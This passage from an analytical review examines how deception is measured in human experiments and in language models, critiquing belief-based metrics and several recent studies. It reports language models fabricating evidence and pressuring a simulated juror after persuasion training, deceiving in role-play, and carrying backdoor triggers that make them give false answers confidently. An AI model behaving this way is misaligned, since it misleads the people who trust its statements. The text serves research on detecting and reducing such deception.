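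The model based on distances clearly fit the judgments of detectives best when they knew that the thief was avoiding suspicion. Its weight for each distance was fitted to the detectives' own answers, so it describes their judgments without explaining them. But it shows that they could have reached those judgments without simulating a thief. Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deceptive actions but may struggle to reason about other people's.

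### When money is at stake

The marble, pirate and crumb models mostly assume that a sender who can deceive will want to. Economists have studied whether this is true. *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005) reports an experiment in which a receiver chooses between two options after hearing from a sender, and only the sender knows what each option pays. Senders lied more often when they stood to gain more, and less often when the lie would cost the receiver more.

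Senders cared how much the receiver would lose, and a model of the receiver's beliefs does not explain why. A sender who wants only money and expects the receiver to follow the message should lie whether the receiver loses a little or a lot. A fixed dislike of lying doesn't explain the pattern either, since the dislike would be the same for every lie. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, argue that guilt explains it. In their theory, people feel guilty when they leave someone with less than they think that person expected. This explanation is moral, but it also depends on what the sender thinks the receiver believes. It could explain why poker players rarely feel bad about bluffing, since their opponents expect it.

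Counting lies can also misrepresent how many people intend to deceive. The economist Matthias Sutter pointed out in 2009 that some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver not to believe it. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini study such senders in *Who's the deceiver* by combining a sender-receiver game with questions about beliefs. A theory based only on people's dislike of false statements would classify these senders as honest. To identify them as deceivers, a researcher has to know what they expected the receiver to do.

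Other experiments use games in which the sender knows a number and wants the receiver to believe that it is higher. In theory, if both sides are rational, the sender's messages can convey only limited information. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders revealed more information and receivers relied on the messages more than this theory predicts. Average earnings were still very close to the theory's predictions, so earnings alone would not have revealed the difference. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour in Taiwan. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) reports that both the exaggeration and the extra information persisted when senders wrote their own messages instead of using multiple-choice ones, which might have encouraged exaggeration.

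Limited reasoning can explain why the messages reveal so much. If the receiver believes every message, a sender who wants the receiver to choose one number too high adds 1. If the receiver expects this and subtracts 1, the sender adds 2. Senders who stop after a step or two of this reasoning would reveal a lot even while trying to deceive, because receivers can correct for a predictable exaggeration, as the sophisticated investors did with the analyst's valuations. A dislike of big lies would also limit exaggeration, so this result fits both explanations.

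Ettinger and Jehiel tested the tactic of telling the truth until the moment that matters. Each receiver played 20 rounds with the same sender, and round 5 counted for more than the others. Some senders were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong. After each round, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied.

Suppose that one sender in five is a machine. If every human sender told the truth four times and then lied in round 5, a rational receiver would learn nothing from the four true messages about who was human. The receiver would expect a lie in round 5 with probability 0.8, and the tactic would fail. But if the receiver expects human senders to lie half the time in every round, each true message doubles the odds that the sender is a machine. Four true messages raise those odds from 1:4 to 4:1, and the receiver then expects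 the truth in round 5 with probability 0.9.

Ettinger and Jehiel found that human senders used this tactic much more often than they would if both sides were fully rational. The result fits their theory that receivers know how often senders lie on average but not when. It is also consistent with receivers simply trusting anyone who had not yet lied to them.

The chance to build a reputation also affects which lies people choose. In an experiment on financial markets, Villeval and a co-author found that people with a reputation to protect switched from lies that others could later detect to lies they could deny. If people avoided lies only because they disliked lying, they would have less reason to switch from one kind to another.

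### Dislike of lying, trust and rules of thumb

The different explanations of senders' behaviour can be compared by asking what a sender would do for a single motive:

| Situation | Sender who wants only points and models the receiver | Sender who only dislikes lying | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver expects more red marbles | Tells bigger lies | Does not change | Told bigger lies |
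| Nobody can detect the lie | Tells the most profitable lie | Tells small lies or none | Often avoided the biggest lies |
| A lie would benefit both sides | Lies | May still refuse | Some refused |

The last result comes from Erat and Gneezy's study of white lies. Neither motive alone explains all three results, and Oey and colleagues accept that people may weigh both. A dislike of lying can determine whether someone lies, and their model of the receiver determines which lie they tell.

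The main rival to the Bayesian account of receivers is truth-default theory, proposed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine. It holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, and that this usually works because most statements are honest. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge whether a speaker is lying. On average they are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Levine has suggested that only a few speakers are easy to read. If judges were always right about 8% of speakers and guessed about the others, they would score 54%.

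A listener who follows Bayes' rule will often trust most people too. Suppose that 5% of statements are lies and that liars are twice as likely as honest speakers to hesitate. When a speaker hesitates, the listener should raise the probability of a lie from 5% to only about 9.5%, and will normally still believe the statement. People may therefore do poorly in such experiments because the cues are weak, as studies of facial expressions and pauses have found, and not because they reason badly.

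The two accounts differ more when a claim is improbable or the speaker has an obvious motive. Receivers in the marble game rejected reports of high numbers more often when there were few red marbles in the box. A fixed presumption of honesty can't explain this. But under truth-default theory, people can become suspicious, and a game that rewards players for catching lies gives them a reason to. The result shows that receivers compare claims with what they know about the world, which they could do without simulating the sender.

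Simple rules may even work better than elaborate reasoning. Teo and colleagues cite research in which people detected lies more accurately when they relied on simple cues. The researchers also suggest that detectives might simulate suspects more carefully if mistakes had worse consequences, or if the distance from the crumbs to each room were a less useful clue.

Nearly all these results are averages over many people. Oey and colleagues warn that a group can appear to follow a model that few of its members follow. Their players also switched roles after every round, which may have prompted them to think about the other role more than they otherwise would have.

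## How is deception measured in conversations with language models?

Most of the experiments on people and artificial agents allow only a few signals, such as two actions or a reported count of up to ten marbles. A language model can say almost anything, so a researcher has to decide what counts as evidence in a conversation and work out what the receiver believes afterwards. A common method is to ask a judge, usually another language model, whether each statement is false or deceptive. A newer method tracks the receiver's beliefs instead.

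### A buyer who believes nearly everything

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, consider a seller who describes a house to a buyer, who then decides whether to view it. The buyer updates on what the seller says, using a possibly mistaken model of the seller's policy, and makes the best response to the resulting beliefs. The buyer's regret is the reward lost by having listened, compared with acting on prior beliefs alone. The seller is deceptive if this regret is positive and altruistic if it is negative. (The paper's formula subtracts the two rewards in the opposite order from this description, presumably by mistake.)

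The reward can be the buyer's practical payoff, the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs, or both. Fifty people rated how deceptive the sender was in ten versions of each of three situations. The table shows how closely each kind of regret, and GPT-4's own ratings, correlated with theirs:

| Situation | Regret in payoff | Regret in beliefs | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
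| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings followed the damage to beliefs more closely than the damage to payoffs, which fits the view that deception need not harm its victim. The combined measure matched the ratings best, but its weights came from a regression on people's ratings. If it was tested on the same ratings, it could not have done worse than any of the measures it combines.

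A follow-up study, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), applies this approach to language models. It describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. In the house sale, the five facts are whether the house is big, has a garage, is in a quiet neighbourhood, has a basement and has a backyard. Each message from the seller affirms, denies or omits each fact. The buyer is naive and assumes that anything the seller says about a fact is correct with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small.

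If the buyer's credence in a fact is *p* and the seller affirms it, Bayes' rule gives a new credence of

*p*(1 − ε) / [*p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε].

With ε equal to 0.1, a credence of 0.5 rises to 0.9, and a credence of 0.2 rises to 0.69. The buyer learns nothing when the seller omits a fact, because the buyer's model of the seller covers only the facts the seller mentions. Like the investors who believed every number they heard, the buyer reasons correctly from a mistaken view of the sender.

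### Five measures and one house

The 2025 study compares five measures of deception. Three come from a judge that knows the true facts and looks at the sender's messages one at a time: the share that are deceptive, the share that are false, and an average rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5. The other two depend on the receiver's beliefs. If the sender sends *n* messages, they are

belief change = (1/*n*) × the sum, over messages and facts, of |new credence − previous credence|

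belief misalignment = (1/*n*) × (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth).

The distance from the truth is the sum, over all the facts, of the gap between the receiver's credence in each fact and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Abdulhai and colleagues call the first measure, belief change, "deceptive regret" and trace it to the 2024 paper. The two measures differ because regret in the 2024 paper is negative when the conversation helps the receiver, whereas belief change is never negative.

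Suppose that a house has a garage but the neighbourhood is noisy. The buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 in a garage and in a quiet neighbourhood, and ε is 0.1. Each seller in this table sends two messages:

| What the seller says | Share of false messages | Belief change | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a garage; the area is noisy | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| There is a garage; the area is quiet | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
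| There is no garage; the area is quiet | 1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Talks about the weather twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belief change is the same for the honest seller and the seller who lies twice, since both move each of the buyer's credences by 0.4. Misalignment distinguishes them, but it also lets a truth cancel out a lie, so the second seller, who tells one truth and one lie, scores 0 even if the buyer cares only about noise. Because the total is divided by the number of messages, a seller who lies twice can also lower the score from 0.4 to 0.2 by adding two remarks about the weather.

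Misalignment uses the receiver's prior as its baseline, as Fallis and Lewis do. A seller who says nothing about the noise therefore scores 0, although Sobel would count this as deceptive because the seller could have told the truth. The results also depend on the choice of a naive receiver, because average misalignment can be positive only if the receiver has mistaken expectations.

### A language model in place of Bayes' rule

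In their experiments, Abdulhai and colleagues estimate the receiver's beliefs with a language model instead of calculating them from the formula. After each message, they ask the model for an integer that represents its best guess at what the receiver believes about each fact. In their published examples, every belief is 0 or 1. A rise in credence from 0.6 to 0.9 would not show up, while a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 might look like a complete change of mind.

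One of these examples is a short conversation in which the seller tells the truth throughout. The house is big, quiet and has a backyard, but it has no garage or basement. The buyer starts out believing that it has all five features. The seller first says that the house is big, has no garage and is in a quiet neighbourhood, and then says that it has a backyard but no basement. The recorded beliefs are:

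| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Before the conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second reading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The buyer changes two beliefs, then three, then one, so the belief change score is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2. The misalignment score is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. Abdulhai and colleagues present this as a flaw in the belief change measure because it gives an honest seller a high score, while the negative misalignment score correctly shows that the buyer learned the truth.

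Much of that high score, however, comes from the readings of the buyer's beliefs. Four of the six changes occur because the buyer supposedly stops believing that the house has a backyard and a quiet neighbourhood and then believes it again, although the seller never denied either. A buyer who believed the seller would have changed only two beliefs, about the garage and the basement. There are also three readings, but the seller speaks only twice.

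Misalignment is less sensitive to this problem because it uses only the first and last readings, but those can be wrong too. In the study's example of deception by omission, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and has fewer staff than the donor thinks. The donor believed both falsehoods from the start, so neither adds to the misalignment score of 0.25. The score comes from the donor wrongly concluding that the charity has high administrative costs and no longer believing in a planned kitchen in Kenya, which the worker has described throughout the conversation. Both errors make the charity look worse than it is, the opposite of what a fundraiser would want.

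A third example suggests one way the readings go wrong. A patient begins with correct beliefs about five ways to boost energy. The nutritionist says protein helps, and according to the next reading, the patient rejects three other methods that also work. The new beliefs exactly match the list of methods the patient is willing to try, so the language model may have reported what the patient wanted instead of what the patient believed.

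If the receiver is a language model, another model may still be a reasonable guide to what it would say it believes, but people's beliefs are harder to estimate. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investment. The aim could be harmful or beneficial. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model.

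Language models' predictions of the changes in these ratings had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, which corresponds to between 9% and 25% of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the changes, and others underestimated them. Shen and colleagues also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion in text, and none of their scores tracked how far people's beliefs moved. The statements were mostly matters of opinion, so the study does not test whether models can predict when people's beliefs will become less accurate. But it does suggest that researchers should ask people what they believe. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) takes this approach, measuring belief in a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, both before and after a model argued for or against it.

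### Agreement with human judgment

Abdulhai and colleagues tested their measures on four tasks. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist tries to improve a patient's habits, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations, 15 from each task. The measures correlated with their ratings as follows:

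| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Belief change | 0.738 |
| Share of deceptive messages | 0.672 |
| Share of false messages | 0.609 |
| Average rating by the judge | 0.584 |

These correlations are high, and highest for the two measures based on beliefs, but the ranking of the measures is less certain. If each conversation counts as one observation, a correlation of 0.788 from 60 conversations has a 95% range of about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the correlations for both belief change and the share of deceptive messages. The high correlation for belief change is also surprising, because that measure gives the same score to honest and dishonest sellers. Perhaps the conversations with large changes of belief were mostly deceptive, in which case the test could do little to distinguish the two belief-based measures.

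The raters also did not take part in the conversations, so their ratings identify which conversations look deceptive to an observer, not what the participants came to believe.

### What a score of 0.41 means

The study then used misalignment to compare eight language models released in 2023 and 2024, without telling them to deceive. Two pairs of Llama models show the effect of instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow requests and give answers that people prefer:

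| Task | Average of eight models | Llama 8B, before and after tuning | Llama 70B, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.42 | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.20, 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.40 | 0.44, 0.13 | 0.52, 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.53 | 0.66, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.30 | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.31 |

The average score over all models and tasks is 0.41. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that language models often deceive by default. They also conclude that tuned models become more deceptive when deception helps them succeed, and they cite the house sale and bargaining as examples. Their figures support this for the house sale but not for bargaining, where tuning halved the smaller model's score and left the larger one's unchanged.

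The first claim depends on how the misalignment scores were scaled. Before rescaling, misalignment is negative when a receiver's beliefs move closer to the truth, but the published scores run from 0 to 1, so the researchers must have rescaled them. The original measure's theoretical limits are equally far above and below zero. If the rescaling is linear between those limits, a conversation that leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged scores 0.5, and an average of 0.41 means that receivers' beliefs became more accurate on average.

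The study also reports that scores in the house sale usually fall between −1 and 0.5 before rescaling. If rescaling turned these limits into 0 and 1, no change in the buyer's beliefs would score 0.67. The average model in that task would then have moved the buyer about 0.36 of a fact closer to the truth with each message, and even the highest scorer, the tuned Llama 70B, would have left the buyer no worse informed. A score of 0 would mean "no deception" only if the rescaling discarded all movement towards the truth.

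This affects the study's best-known results. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues report that tuned models deceive by as much as "43% away from the truth on average", but if the scale is linear, a score of 0.43 means movement toward the truth. The six tuned models in the comparison also average 0.41, while the two untuned ones average 0.43. Another headline figure, that models deceive in 26% of turns, seems more reliable because it matches the average share of messages that the judge called deceptive and does not depend on the rescaling.

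A measure of deception should rise when a sender is told to lie. In bargaining, misalignment did rise for six of the eight models. In the house sale, however, five models had higher misalignment when told to be honest than when told to lie, and a sixth had the same score both times. The tuned Llama 70B scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made models resist the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest overcompensated, for instance by adding too many caveats. Errors in the recorded beliefs are at least as plausible an explanation.

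### Training for accuracy and training for persuasion

Abdulhai and colleagues also used misalignment as a penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained a small Llama model to play the house seller and compared it with the instruction-tuned version:

| Seller | Task reward | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate selected conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
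| Trained for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained against misalignment, best method | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best method lowered misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11. The study reports this as a 77.6% reduction in deception, but the percentage means little because 0 on this scale may not mean no deception. If the scale is linear, both sellers informed the buyer, and the trained one did so much more. That would still be a real improvement, unless the seller only learned to say things the judge scores well. This is a concern because the same kind of judge supplied both the penalty and the final score.

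Task reward fell by a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The training method, rather than honesty, may have caused the drop, because a seller trained only for reward also ended up at 0.40. Results for the seller that imitated selected conversations support this explanation, since its misalignment halved and its reward barely fell.

Training can also increase deception. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded newer models for changing a receiver's belief, whether or not the change was towards the truth. Their main task uses records of 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. The sender acts as the prosecutor and is supposed to use only evidence from a fixed list. The receiver, a larger language model, acts as a juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of three messages.

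With a stubborn juror who started at 0.1, two untrained senders of different sizes raised this probability by 0.49 and 0.37 on average. After training, both raised it by 0.86, to about 0.96. A juror who knew the sender's policy and had an accurate prior would have stayed at 0.1 on average. But this juror's prior may not have been accurate, since it came from the juror's instructions and many of the defendants may well have been guilty.

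The senders' messages are stronger evidence of deception. The senders invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards. They also misrepresented real evidence more often after training and pressured the juror more, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". They invented more evidence against the stubborn juror than against one who started at 0.5. Across conversations, misrepresentation, pressure and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of conviction, but so were some legitimate tactics, including logical argument.

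Wei and colleagues also tested their senders on the house sale and the nutrition advice, without further training. The senders invented more there too, and the larger one's inventions more than doubled. Because the study counted inventions instead of misalignment, its results do not show whether newer models mislead buyers more or less than those of 2024. They do show that rewarding senders based on belief produces very different behavior depending on whether the reward also depends on the truth. Penalties for misconduct helped most when Wei and colleagues combined them with guidance on acceptable tactics and a few honest examples to imitate.

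The same model was both the receiver in these trials and the judge that identified the inventions, so a weakness in it could affect both results. Language models also differ as receivers. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* studies their credulity in its own right, measuring belief shifts in Werewolf.

### Did the sender know?

An invented piece of evidence may be a lie or a mistake, and misalignment does not distinguish the two. Wei and colleagues tried to do so by asking the senders about their inventions. One case concerned Francis Smith, who was tried for killing a man in Hammersmith in 1804 during a ghost scare. A sender had made a claim that was not in the evidence, that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The researchers showed the sender the evidence and asked whether the claim was true, sometimes as a separate question and sometimes during the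 trial.

As training went on, senders became worse at recognising inventions, even though the inventions became more obvious. They also made more errors when answering mid-trial than when answering separately. Wei and colleagues conclude that the inventions include both deception and honest error. This is reasonable if the answers reveal what the sender believes, but a sender that has just made a claim to win a case has an incentive to stand by it.

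Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this difficulty affects nearly all research on detecting deception by language models. They attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This is similar to the causal definition of deception, in which beliefs are inferred from what an agent would do in other situations. An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can usually infer the third. For example, an observer can assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain.

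Deception is harder to measure in conversation because a model's words are its only actions. When a man says a bridge is safe but takes a longer route to avoid it, his choice of route shows that he doesn't believe what he said. But when a model says the bridge is safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, neither statement is better evidence of what it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act through software tools, whose actions can conflict with their words.

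Observing a model in a slightly different situation may not show what it believed in the original one, because the new situation can change its beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. A researcher who knew only that Gemini normally gives its own name might record the first case as a lie, even though the instruction may have given Gemini a false belief.

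Role-play causes a similar problem. In one widely used test, a model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a secure building is safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said it was, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a character in a story might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would likely write the test's prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. It may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. The same doubt applies when a language model is told to lie to a house buyer, particularly if the buyer is another language model.

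### Asking a model what it believes

Despite these problems, a model's own reports can carry useful information. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available models how likely each of their answers was to be correct ("reported belief") and how firmly they could defend it if challenged ("commitment"). A sincere speaker would normally give similar replies to both questions.

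When instructed to give false answers, the models reported an average belief of 0.05 to 0.12 in those answers, while their commitment averaged 0.21 to 0.52. An instruction to sound as certain as possible raised one model's commitment to 0.85 on one set of questions but left its reported belief at 0.05. When they deceived without instructions, two of the models also showed higher commitment than reported belief in their deceptive answers, but not in their other answers.

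The instruction to lie does not fully explain the low reported beliefs. When Asad and colleagues showed the same two models their answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions, the models gave the uninstructed deceptive answers an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with about 0.8 for the rest. The difference between belief and commitment also matters for receivers. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same question, human readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher commitment.

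Low reported belief was a fairly good sign of uninstructed deception. Asad and colleagues scored it by how often a deceptive answer had a lower reported belief than a non-deceptive one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 across models and tests. However, they depend on which answers were labelled deceptive by another language model, which was given the senders' written reasoning and the correct answers. Its labels agreed well with those of human raters, but as Smith and colleagues point out, labels based on written reasoning can miss deception that a model never writes down. Since correct answers were rarely labelled deceptive, the scores may also partly reflect the senders' ability to recognise false answers of any kind.

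The method fails when training has made a model treat a falsehood as true. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models reported average beliefs of 0.84 and 0.87 in their false answers, and for one of them, reported belief separated false answers from true ones no better than chance. Such a model may sincerely believe what it says, or it may have learned to report high confidence along with the wrong answer. Either way, it misleads a receiver who trusts it, and measuring the receiver's beliefs would detect this even though the model's own reports do not.
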